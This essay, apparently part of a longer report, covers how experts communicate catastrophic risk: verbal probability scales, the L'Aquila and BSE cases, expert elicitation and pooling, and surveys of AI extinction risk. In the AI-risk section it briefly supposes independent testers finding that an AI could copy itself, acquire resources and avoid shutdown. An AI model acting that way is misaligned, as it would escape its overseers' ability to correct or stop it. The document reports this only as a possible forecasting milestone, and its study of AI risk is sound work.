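For catastrophic risks, the more serious problem is that the scales in the table don't separate very low probabilities. On the IPCC's scale, 1 in 200 and one in a billion are both "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is five million times larger. The American scale has no term for a probability below 1%. Neither scale distinguishes between any of the port adviser's figures, so if she used their terms, she could revise her median from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 300 without changing a word of her advice. This mattered little for the scales' original purposes, since climate scientists and intelligence analysts mostly report on things that have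 a fair chance of happening. Mastrandrea and colleagues themselves prefer a numerical range to the verbal terms when there is enough information to give one.

The IPCC reports confidence separately from likelihood, on a second scale running from "very low" to "very high". Authors should assign a likelihood to an event only when their confidence is high or very high. Applied strictly, this rule would leave many catastrophic risks with no likelihood, because the evidence on them is poor. But Mastrandrea and colleagues also let authors who know the direction of an effect but not its size report the direction and their confidence in it. Authors who know only the order of magnitude can report that. These options suit added risks, since an adviser may be quite sure that an action raises a danger but have little idea how large the danger is.

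Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is clear to someone who knows both scales, but a busy minister may remember only "high confidence" and "attack". American agencies learned to be careful about this from past mistakes. The National Intelligence University includes the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which was badly wrong, among those that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded to that estimate and to the attacks of September 2001 with a law requiring reviews of whether analysts express their uncertainty properly. Even specialists struggle to keep the distinction, and *Confident, likely, or both?* reports criticism that the differences between the IPCC's scales remain unclear.

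### What readers take the words to mean

A scale works only if readers use it, and most don't. Budescu, Broomell and Por, in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, found that American readers gave the IPCC's terms meanings of their own, and that showing them the conversion table helped only slightly. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* reports a later run of the experiment, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. One sentence stated that heat waves and heavy rain would "very likely" become more frequent. The IPCC means a probability above 90%, but the vast majority of readers put it at around 70%, according to Fordham University. *Lost in translation?* found that Chinese readers departed much further from the IPCC's meanings than British readers did, so language or culture also makes a difference.

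When people interpret probability terms, they tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma of SciDev.Net that he worried this would dilute the IPCC's warnings. For a rare disaster, the same tendency exaggerates the risk. A council that hears "very unlikely" may well imagine a probability above 10% when the adviser means 1 in 30,000. People also vary more in how they interpret negative terms such as "unlikely", which advisers on small risks need most, than positive terms such as "likely".

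Putting numbers next to the words helped, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of readers whose interpretation matched the IPCC's. But only a small minority had interpreted "very likely" correctly without numbers, so many people probably still misread it with them. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC adopt the combined format and let authors narrow the range where the data allow, as in "likely (65%–75%)". That freedom is essential for small risks, because "exceptionally unlikely (0–1%)" covers everything from 1 in 100 downwards. EFSA puts the number first because English speakers then interpret the two together more consistently. *When unlikely outcomes occur* found that numerical forecasts did the least damage to the forecaster's credibility when the unlikely event happened, so advisers who fear embarrassment in that situation may be better off giving a number.

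An outcome's severity also affects how readers interpret a probability phrase. Common events are often mild and disasters are usually rare, so earlier researchers had found it hard to separate the effects of severity and frequency. In experiments published in 2011, the psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner varied the severity while trying to keep everything else the same. Readers gave a higher probability to the same phrase when it described a worse outcome. One explanation is that people would rather overestimate the chance of a disaster than underestimate it. Mastrandrea and colleagues had already warned the IPCC's authors that readers might interpret phrases this way.

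Phrases can also differ in whether they draw attention to the chance that something will happen or the chance that it won't. In 1999, Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, psychologists in Norway, published an experiment about a woman considering an expensive new migraine treatment. About nine in ten participants who read that there was "some possibility" it would help her recommended it, compared with only about a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. People understand both phrases to mean roughly a 30% chance. When participants were given a figure of 30–35% instead, a little under 60% recommended the treatment.

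The port's adviser could therefore write "there is some possibility of a catastrophic fire" or "a catastrophic fire is very doubtful", mean the same thing by both, and push the council in opposite directions. She may not notice that she has made a recommendation. A number does not remove this problem completely, because somebody has to choose which outcome to attach it to. EFSA tells its communicators to give the general public the more likely outcome, so that a 5% chance of harm becomes "95% certain" that there will be none. This rule works poorly for catastrophes, because "over 99.9% certain that there will be no fire" is accurate but directs attention away from the outcome the council asked about. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving the probability of both outcomes, which adds a clause but seems better here.

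### When a tiny risk grows two-hundredfold

An adviser often also has to explain how a risk has changed, and the choice between absolute and relative figures strongly affects how large the change seems. Suppose a town of 70,000 people normally has a 1 in 200,000 chance of a destructive earthquake in any given week. A series of small tremors begins, and seismologists now put the chance for the coming week at 1 in 1,000.

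In relative terms, the risk is 200 times higher. In absolute terms, it has risen by just under 0.1 percentage points, and there is still a 99.9% chance that nothing will happen. Both descriptions are correct, but a mayor may order an evacuation after hearing only the relative increase or take no action after hearing only the absolute one.

Suppose the earthquake would kill 300 people. The expected number of deaths in an ordinary week is 300 ÷ 200,000, or 0.0015. During the tremors it is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3. Moving everyone out for a week at €500 per person would cost €35 million. Even if this prevented every death, the town would spend about €117 million per expected life saved. The mayor would also have to order about a thousand such evacuations, on average, for one to coincide with the earthquake.

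A cheaper measure could be justified. For €100,000, the town could warn people in the weakest buildings and open a sports hall where they could sleep. If this prevented a tenth of the deaths, it would cost about €3.3 million per expected life saved, which many governments would consider reasonable. In an ordinary week, the same measure would cost about €670 million per life. The mayor can see from the absolute risk that evacuation is probably not worth it, and from the relative change why she should take the cheaper measure this week even though it would have made no sense last week.

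How small a risk sounds also depends on the period it covers. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake in a given week sounds small, but if that weekly chance held all year, the chance of an earthquake that year would be about 5%.

Hart and colleagues would object to giving the mayor both relative and absolute figures. They advise giving laypeople only absolute figures, because experiments suggest that a relative figure sways people even when the absolute figure is next to it. A drug that cuts a risk from 8% to 4% sounds more effective when its maker announces a 50% reduction. The concern is real, but an adviser can address it by giving the two absolute levels with the same denominator: "The chance for this week has risen from 5 in a million to 1,000 in a million." Anyone who wants the ratio can work out that the risk is 200 times higher, and will already have seen the absolute levels. On the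 IPCC's verbal scale, by contrast, the earthquake would have been "exceptionally unlikely" both before and during the tremors.

### L'Aquila

The people of L'Aquila, in central Italy, heard no such figures in the spring of 2009. Small earthquakes had been shaking the city for months, and a local laboratory technician was alarming people with predictions based on radon gas. On 31 March, a day after a stronger tremor, the government's advisory commission on major risks met in the city. Enzo Boschi, then Italy's best-known seismologist, said at the meeting that a large earthquake like the one that wrecked the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but could not be completely ruled out.

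The public got a different message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the civil protection department, who gave a television interview before the meeting began. He said scientists saw no danger because the tremors were steadily releasing energy, and he agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should relax with a glass of wine. He was wrong about the physics, because a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 2,800 times as much energy as a magnitude 4 earthquake, and a few small tremors therefore barely reduce the energy available for a large one. If anything, a cluster of them makes a large earthquake somewhat more likely for a while.

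In the early hours of 6 April, an earthquake of about magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people. Some families had traditionally spent the night outdoors after a tremor. Relatives of the dead testified that tremors had also struck that evening, and that their families had stayed indoors because of the reassurance.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecution had asked for. The judge faulted them for assessing the risk superficially and reassuring people without good grounds. Many scientists abroad protested because they thought the court was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths but cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's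 highest court confirmed both outcomes a year later.

The appeal judges were probably right to separate the two. Boschi's statement to the meeting was scientifically defensible, and De Bernardinis had already spoken by then. But "unlikely, though it cannot be ruled out" was useless to a family deciding where to sleep. It would have been true in any other week of the previous three centuries, and it contained nothing about whether the tremors had changed the odds. After the disaster, an international commission of seismologists set up by the Italian government recommended that authorities regularly publish short-term probabilities, which it noted can rise a hundredfold or more and still stay below 1%. Some residents given such a figure would have stayed in bed anyway, and nobody can tell how many would have gone outside.

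### BSE

British ministers faced a slower version of the same problem with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, a fatal brain disease that vets first identified in cattle in 1986. The government asked a working party under Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, whether the disease could harm people. Nobody had direct evidence, so the experts reasoned mainly from scrapie, a similar disease that had existed in sheep for some 200 years without any sign that people caught it from eating sheep.

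The working party's report, published in February 1989, described the risk to humans as remote and found it "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health. In the next sentence, the working party warned that if this judgment was wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious". It thus gave a low probability, admitted that it might be mistaken and said how serious the harm could be, which is most of what a decision-maker needs. But it put no number on "remote" and did little to explain how much of its case depended on the comparison with sheep.

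Over the next few years ministers and officials repeated the first half of this advice and mostly left out the second. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera to show that British beef was safe. In March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE. The new form has since killed more than 170 people in Britain.

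The public inquiry under Lord Phillips, a senior judge, concluded in October 2000 that the government had not lied, because ministers believed the risk was remote. They had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction, and the inquiry judged that their "campaign of reassurance was a mistake". It also found that people had cited the Southwood report for years as if it were a scientific certainty rather than a provisional opinion.

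In November 1989 ministers banned the parts of cattle most likely to carry the infection, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food, a stricter measure than the working party had recommended. But according to the inquiry, the government did not explain the possible risk to humans even to the people who had to carry out and enforce such precautions. A slaughterhouse worker who believed that beef was perfectly safe had little reason to take care to remove every piece of spinal cord.

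## Collecting and combining expert judgments

The four members of the working party on BSE published one shared judgment, that the risk to people was remote. Ministers could not tell whether all four had reached that view separately or whether a doubter had given way in discussion. *Expert elicitation* is a structured way to collect each expert's own probabilities, usually before the group settles on anything. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* describes it as one of the few options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence. Elicitation can also reveal disagreement. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which collected judgments about two flame retardants, notes that experts often hold a wider range of opinions than official risk assessments report.

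### Running an elicitation

Suppose the port's adviser asks nine engineers about the gas tankers instead of relying on her own figure. She first has to define the event so precisely that everyone would later agree on whether it had happened. "A catastrophic fire" is too vague, so she asks about "a fire at the terminal that kills at least ten people within a year." The council needs to know how much risk the tankers would add, so she asks each engineer for two probabilities, one assuming that the tankers come and one assuming that they don't.

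She then briefs the engineers. They all get the same accident records and port plans, and they practise on a few questions with known answers. Many people discover only at this stage that the ranges they give are too narrow.

Next, each engineer writes down an estimate in private, starting with the lowest and highest plausible values because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Privacy keeps the most senior engineer from influencing the others' estimates.

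The engineers then exchange reasons. One may have assumed that tugs would escort every tanker, while another knows of two near misses at a similar port. Some of the disagreement may disappear when they find they had read the question differently. Afterwards, each engineer revises their own estimate in private, and the adviser keeps both sets of estimates and the reasons.

The adviser's form should also let experts decline to answer. The flame-retardant experts complained that they could only choose "very low confidence" when they wanted to say "I don't know". If the adviser makes someone who has no view give a number, she won't be able to tell it from the numbers given by experts who do have one.

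### Four protocols

The best-known protocols differ mainly in how the experts talk to each other and who produces the final figure.

| Protocol | Exchange between experts | Final figure |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous and in writing, over several rounds | The analyst summarises the last round |
| IDEA | Open discussion between two private estimates | The analyst combines the second estimates by a formula |
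| Sheffield method (SHELF) | Discussion led by a facilitator, after private estimates | The group agrees on one probability distribution |
| Cooke's classical model | Usually little or none | The analyst weights each expert by performance on test questions |

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts give estimates anonymously, see the group's median, and then revise their answers. Anonymity protects junior experts, but people may drift towards the median just because they can see it. In the IDEA method ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers with each other, and then answer alone again.

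In SHELF, the group agrees on a probability distribution that represents what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. An expert can accept that distribution without giving up her own view. The council gets a single answer it can use immediately, but it may not learn that two of the nine engineers were far more worried than the rest.

Few studies show which protocol works best. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found that almost every choice of method has little empirical evidence behind it. An adviser who expects experts to disagree seriously should therefore choose a protocol that keeps their individual estimates, even if she also combines them.

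### Cooke's weights

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, wanted experts' influence to depend on how well they performed. His method begins with test questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't, such as how many gas tankers reported leaks in a given year.

For each question an expert gives three values: one that she is 95% sure the answer exceeds, a median, and one that she is 95% sure it falls below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Call these expected shares *p*ᵢ, and call the shares in her actual results *s*ᵢ. The mismatch between them is

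*I* = Σ *s*ᵢ × ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show at least this much mismatch through bad luck. For *n* questions, the analyst finds it by looking up 2*nI* in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. The *information score* is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower compared with a flat spread over all the plausible answers. Then

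weight = calibration score × information score

and an expert whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight at all.

Suppose two engineers each answer 20 questions. For the first, the true answers fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 in the four intervals, exactly the expected split, so her calibration score is 1. For the second, they fall 4, 6, 6 and 4, so his mismatch is 0.31, 2*nI* is about 12.4, and his calibration score is about 0.006. Even if his narrower ranges give him an information score of 2.5 and hers is only 1, his weight is 0.015 and hers is 1, so he gets about 1.5% of the total weight.

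Cooke's reviews of past elicitations mostly favour weighting experts by their performance on test questions over weighting them equally. The decision analyst Robert Clemen found the advantage much less clear when he scored the performance-based weights on questions that had not been used to set them.

A more basic difficulty is that good scores on test questions are weak evidence that an expert's estimate for a rare event is right. Suppose one engineer thinks such a fire has a chance of 1 in a million and another thinks 1 in 10,000. Neither would expect to see one in 20 test cases, or even in 2,000. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 comparable cases without a fire to rule out the higher figure at the usual 95% level. The test questions also concern ordinary quantities, such as leaks per year, and an engineer can estimate those well without knowing whether an unprecedented chain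 of failures is possible. Poor scores are still a reason to doubt an expert who is overconfident about everything.

### Averaging A, B and C

Suppose three engineers estimate the added annual risk of a catastrophic fire at 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The adviser wants to combine, or *pool*, these estimates into one number.

The arithmetic mean is (0.000001 + 0.0001 + 0.01) ÷ 3, which is about 0.0034, or 1 in 300. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product, (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²)^(1/3), which is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. The median is B's estimate, also 1 in 10,000. The adviser's choice of formula can change her answer more than thirtyfold, which might well change the council's decision.

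The *arithmetic mean* preserves expected harm. If the adviser thinks exactly one of the three experts is right but has no idea which, the probability of a fire is the mean of their estimates. C's estimate contributes 99% of that mean. If A changed her estimate to one in a trillion, the mean would hardly move, but if C changed his to 1 in 1,000, it would fall to about 1 in 2,700. The mean is a reasonable method when C may have noticed a danger that the others missed, but a poor one when he may be careless or exaggerating, because his estimate largely determines the result.

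The *geometric mean* treats equal ratios as equal distances. A's estimate is a hundred times below B's and C's is a hundred times above, so A and C cancel out, leaving B's estimate. This is defensible if all three engineers are looking at the same evidence and differ only because people are bad at turning a hunch into a very small number. Taking the geometric mean of the odds gives nearly the same result for small probabilities, and the adviser gets the same answer whether the experts update on new evidence before or after she pools their estimates. With the arithmetic mean the order matters, though only slightly here. If new evidence multiplied everyone's odds by ten, she would get 3.3% by pooling first and 3.1% by updating first.

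A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other estimates are. In a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, seven participants put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero.

The *median* is the middle expert's estimate, so one exaggerated estimate has little effect on it. It would still be 1 in 10,000 if C had said 1 in 2. It therefore describes a large panel well, but it would also stay the same if C turned out to have an excellent argument.

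The adviser can see how much the geometric mean and the median discount C's estimate by finding the weighted average that gives the same answer. If A and B share the remaining weight equally, C gets only about 0.5%. An adviser who reports the risk of a fire as 1 in 10,000 is therefore acting as if the odds were about 200 to 1 against C being right. She should explain her reasons for this, which may be good ones.

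### Experts with different causal models

Granger Morgan, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has run elicitations for decades, argued in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy* (2014) that analysts should not average the estimates of experts who hold different views of how the world works. Suppose A believes that leaking gas would disperse over the harbour, while C believes it would stay near the ground and drift into the town before igniting. An average of 1 in 300 matches neither theory. It also hides which precautions would help, since banning tankers on still nights might prevent most of the fires C expects but would be pointless if A is right.

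In 2007 Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues published the judgments of 12 climate scientists on whether 4°C of warming by 2100 would trigger a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation. Eight gave a probability clearly above zero, and three of those put it above 40%. When experts disagree like this, Morgan advises running the policy analysis separately with each expert's numbers. The disagreement matters for the decision only if these analyses lead to different choices, in which case the decision-maker needs to know about it.

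The usual reply to Morgan's advice is that any decision implies some weighting of the experts. If the council would approve the tankers on A's figure and refuse them on C's, then by approving them it treats C as probably wrong, whether or not it was given an average. This is true of the council's decision, but Morgan's advice is meant for the adviser. If she reports only an average, she has chosen the weights herself. She can leave that choice to the council by reporting the three estimates, the reasons behind them and perhaps an average with its weights stated.

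The estimate an adviser gets can depend heavily on which experts they ask. An October 2005 survey asked public health and technology experts how likely bird flu was to start spreading efficiently between humans within three years. Most of the public health experts answered around 10%, but a more worried minority gave higher figures, as did the technology experts, Fischhoff reports in Issues in Science and Technology.

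Suppose eight health experts had said 10% and two had said 70%. Pooling their answers would give a mean of 22%, which none of them believed, or a median of 10%, which would not reflect the minority's view at all. If ten technology experts who all said 60% then joined the panel, the mean would rise to 41% and the median to 60%, even though nobody had learned anything new about the virus.

The virus did not begin to spread efficiently between people in those three years, which is modest evidence for the majority. Someone who put the chance of spread at 10% gave this outcome a probability of 90%, while someone who said 70% gave it 30%, so the outcome favours the first by three to one.

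### Estimates of catastrophe from AI

Researchers have used several of these methods to ask about AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk, answering only on those they knew about. They spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Between rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons for them. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

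The experts' mean probability of a catastrophe, assuming no new safeguards, was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take cost-effective precautions, both figures fell to 12%, a reduction of a little under half. Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so each expert may have imagined different ones.

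An event counted as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they were forecasting far worse events, such as 800 million deaths. The 24 figures can't be added up because the categories overlap, and one disaster could count under several. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, reflects how far the mean might have moved with a different sample of similar experts, but it doesn't measure how wrong they might all be. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and worried people may be more likely to volunteer.

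Saeri and colleagues found that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. They suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together, might resolve differences that a Delphi study cannot. Results so far are discouraging. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had moved from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.1% to 0.12%. The institute (2024) also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer together. The best candidate was independent testers finding that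 an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but even that would have closed only a small part of the gap.

Another of the institute's studies, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), is a better model for advice on added risk. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. With the same AI capability, the estimate was 0.4% if developers kept such models under their own control with strong protection against misuse and governments made companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders. The added risk was 1.2 percentage points without these safeguards and 0.1 with them. These are still judgments, but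 a legislator can compare them with the cost of the safeguards.

Newspapers more often quote AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* came out in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The project wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023.

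That doubling may reflect a small change of opinion. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of 10% or more. People tend to answer in round numbers, so if a few in every hundred had answered lower, the median could have dropped well below 10%. The mean is higher because a quarter of the researchers gave 25% or more.

Wording can matter even more. The same survey gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 as the year for being able to automate every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the 56-year gap is hard to defend. Answers about extinction have varied less with wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 three versions of that question had a median of 5% and a fourth had 10%. The result is therefore less likely to be an accident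 of phrasing, though the researchers surveyed may still share a mistake.

Averaging cancels out individual errors but leaves shared ones, which are easiest to see when the respondents are machines. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the survey's question and again got about 10%. The models had probably been trained on the published polls, so their answers add almost nothing to those polls. Human panels have a milder form of the same problem when everyone has read the same papers.

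AI systems built specifically for forecasting are less alarmed. In the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock, they put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, as the economist Tim Harford reported in the *Financial Times* in September 2026. The main results are for different events:

| Respondents | Event | Probability |
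|---|---|---|
| 272 AI risk experts (Saeri and colleagues) | By 2030, one kind of AI risk causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Mean 21.5% for the highest-rated risk |
| Worried group and sceptics (Forecasting Research Institute) | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Medians 20% and 0.12% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similar loss of power, with no deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
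| AI forecasting systems (Harford) | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Below 5% |

### The dispute over extinction probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. Their 2024 Normal Tech essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reappeared with a new preface in autumn 2026, after employees of AI companies had begun to publish alarming figures. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

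Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none works for the risk of losing control of a superintelligent machine. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but no species has ever lost control of such a machine, and the extinction of animals and the Industrial Revolution are poor substitutes. The second is to use a reliable model, as astronomers do when they combine physics with past cases to estimate the risk from asteroids, but nobody has such a model of advanced AI. The third is to rely on personal judgment, but it is very hard to check anyone's skill at judging rare events.

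The Brier score, the standard method for scoring forecasts, barely penalises exaggerating very small risks. The penalty is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 1% when the true chance is 1 in 10,000 scores, on average, only about 0.0001 worse than someone who states the true chance. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01 to the average penalty, a hundred times as much. A forecaster can therefore exaggerate risks of around 1 in 10,000 a hundredfold and still have an excellent record.

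Their other argument is about legitimacy. Before governments restrict what people do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, they owe those people a reason that can be examined, and a number that nobody can justify doesn't provide one. Neither author objects to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues more broadly, in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. That asks too much of a single forecast, because rain doesn't refute a weather service that gave it a 30% chance. People trust the service because they can check thousands of its forecasts together, and no one can do this for forecasts of extinction.

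Defenders of these estimates reply that people who won't use numbers still have to judge how likely things are. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has argued that a probability is a clearer way to express a belief that people would otherwise put in vague words. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. This is sensible, but it relies on judging an invasion very unlikely without any record of past invasions or tested theory of aliens. A government that ignored the risk of extinction from AI because nobody could calculate its probability would be making the same kind of judgment, perhaps without noticing.

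Defenders of expert surveys are right that governments can't avoid rough judgments of likelihood, and that a survey is some evidence that a danger deserves attention, but they have not shown that 10% is better supported than 1%. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, and specialists gave 3%. Even without the top and bottom 5% of answers, individual estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%. An adviser who reports that range and the reasons behind it makes a better-supported claim than one who multiplies 10% by the world's population.

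Tetlock addresses the lack of past cases by also forecasting smaller disasters, such as an AI accident that kills a thousand people. Observers can check some of these forecasts within a few years, but forecasters who predict accidents accurately may not be as accurate about extinction.

### How well nearer-term forecasts have done

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would advance. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached it in July 2025. The median biosecurity expert in the 2025 study did not expect AI to match expert virologists on the laboratory test before 2030, but tests suggested that an OpenAI model had already done so. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, leading forecasters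 failed again in the summer of 2026, when they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, by the end of the year.

According to the blog, researchers offer two explanations for the forecasting errors. One is that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so what look like many separate errors may be one large error, in which case future forecasts could be more accurate. The other is that the usual method of starting from historical rates and adjusting slightly may not suit a field that changes this fast.

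The institute's panel has since come to expect faster progress in AI. In a survey that began in April 2026, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. On this question the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, with a median of 2028, while the public's median was 2037 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). A powerful new model was added to the benchmark on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so people who answered early had not seen its result.

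Reports can misstate the judgments of even a good panel. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panel members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average expert expected 23% to say so. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the first version of the report presented this as a 23% probability that the rapid scenario would happen, and the institute corrected it after a critic objected. The expected share of a vote is different from the probability of an outcome, since a plan has almost no chance of passing if everyone is certain that 23% of a committee will vote for it.

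Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress have not necessarily underestimated its dangers. Faster progress leaves less time for safety work, but the extinction estimates also depend on whether people can control the systems, and AI's results in mathematics are weak evidence about that. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the 2022 tournament's short-term questions and found little relation between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about extinction. An adviser therefore can't settle the long-term dispute by siding with whoever was right about the last three years.

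Good forecasts of events don't guarantee good forecasts of what a policy would change. AI forecasting systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. But when the institute tested such systems about a year earlier on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), they did significantly worse. Estimates of added risk depend on conditional questions of this kind.

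## How committees report and settle a split

An adviser who works alone can hand over every estimate she has collected, with the reasons attached. A committee usually has to publish one document in everyone's name, so its members must decide what to do with a disagreement they could not resolve. Suppose the port's nine engineers now sit as a committee. Seven think leaking gas would disperse over the harbour, and two think it would drift into the town. The council might read any of these:

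| Format | What the council reads |
|---|---|
| Consensus text | The tankers would add a small risk, though a larger one cannot be excluded |
| Vote | Seven to two that the tankers are safe enough |
| Minority statement | A reassuring report, with two pages by the dissenters at the back |
| Plural and conditional advice | If gas disperses, the added risk is about 1 in a million a year; if it drifts, about 1 in 100 |
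| Citizen board | After hearing both sides, eight residents would allow the tankers, but not on still nights |

All five could be accurate accounts of the same dispute, but they would leave the council knowing very different things.

### Consensus: the sea-level range of 2007

The IPCC's authors reach agreement by discussion, and government representatives then approve the summary line by line. The main argument for this, which Hulme gives in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, is that people expect experts with the same evidence to reach the same conclusion, so open disagreement can look like bias or unfinished work. A government that has approved every line will also find it harder to dispute the science later.

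In its first three reports, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) treated a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet within a century as unlikely. By 2007, glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had begun to flow into the sea faster, which existing models could not explain, and the panel no longer felt able to judge how likely a collapse was. The IPCC (2007) projected that sea level would rise 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s across its emissions scenarios, assuming the ice flow did not accelerate further. If the flow sped up in proportion to warming, it would add 0.1 to 0.2 metres to the upper end. The panel left this addition out of its totals because understanding of such effects was "too limited to assess their likelihood or to give a best estimate".

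In the summary's table, the warning was only a column heading that described the range as "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". RealClimate (2007) complained that some newspapers then reported that the panel had cut its projection from 88 centimetres to 59, while others said 43. But the midpoints of the ranges had moved by less than 10% since the previous report.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the panel's pursuit of agreement had drawn attention to the expected outcome and away from the extremes. Policymakers fix on whatever number a summary contains. The panel's summary gave a narrower range for sea-level rise than the 2001 report, with a lower maximum, just when scientists had become less sure about the ice. West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, but the summary did not mention it. According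 to the extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the panel could have used expert elicitation to fill the gap. They also recalled that most models of the ozone layer had left out the chemical reactions that turned out to cause the ozone hole. They wanted shorter reports on particular dangers, perhaps by competing teams.

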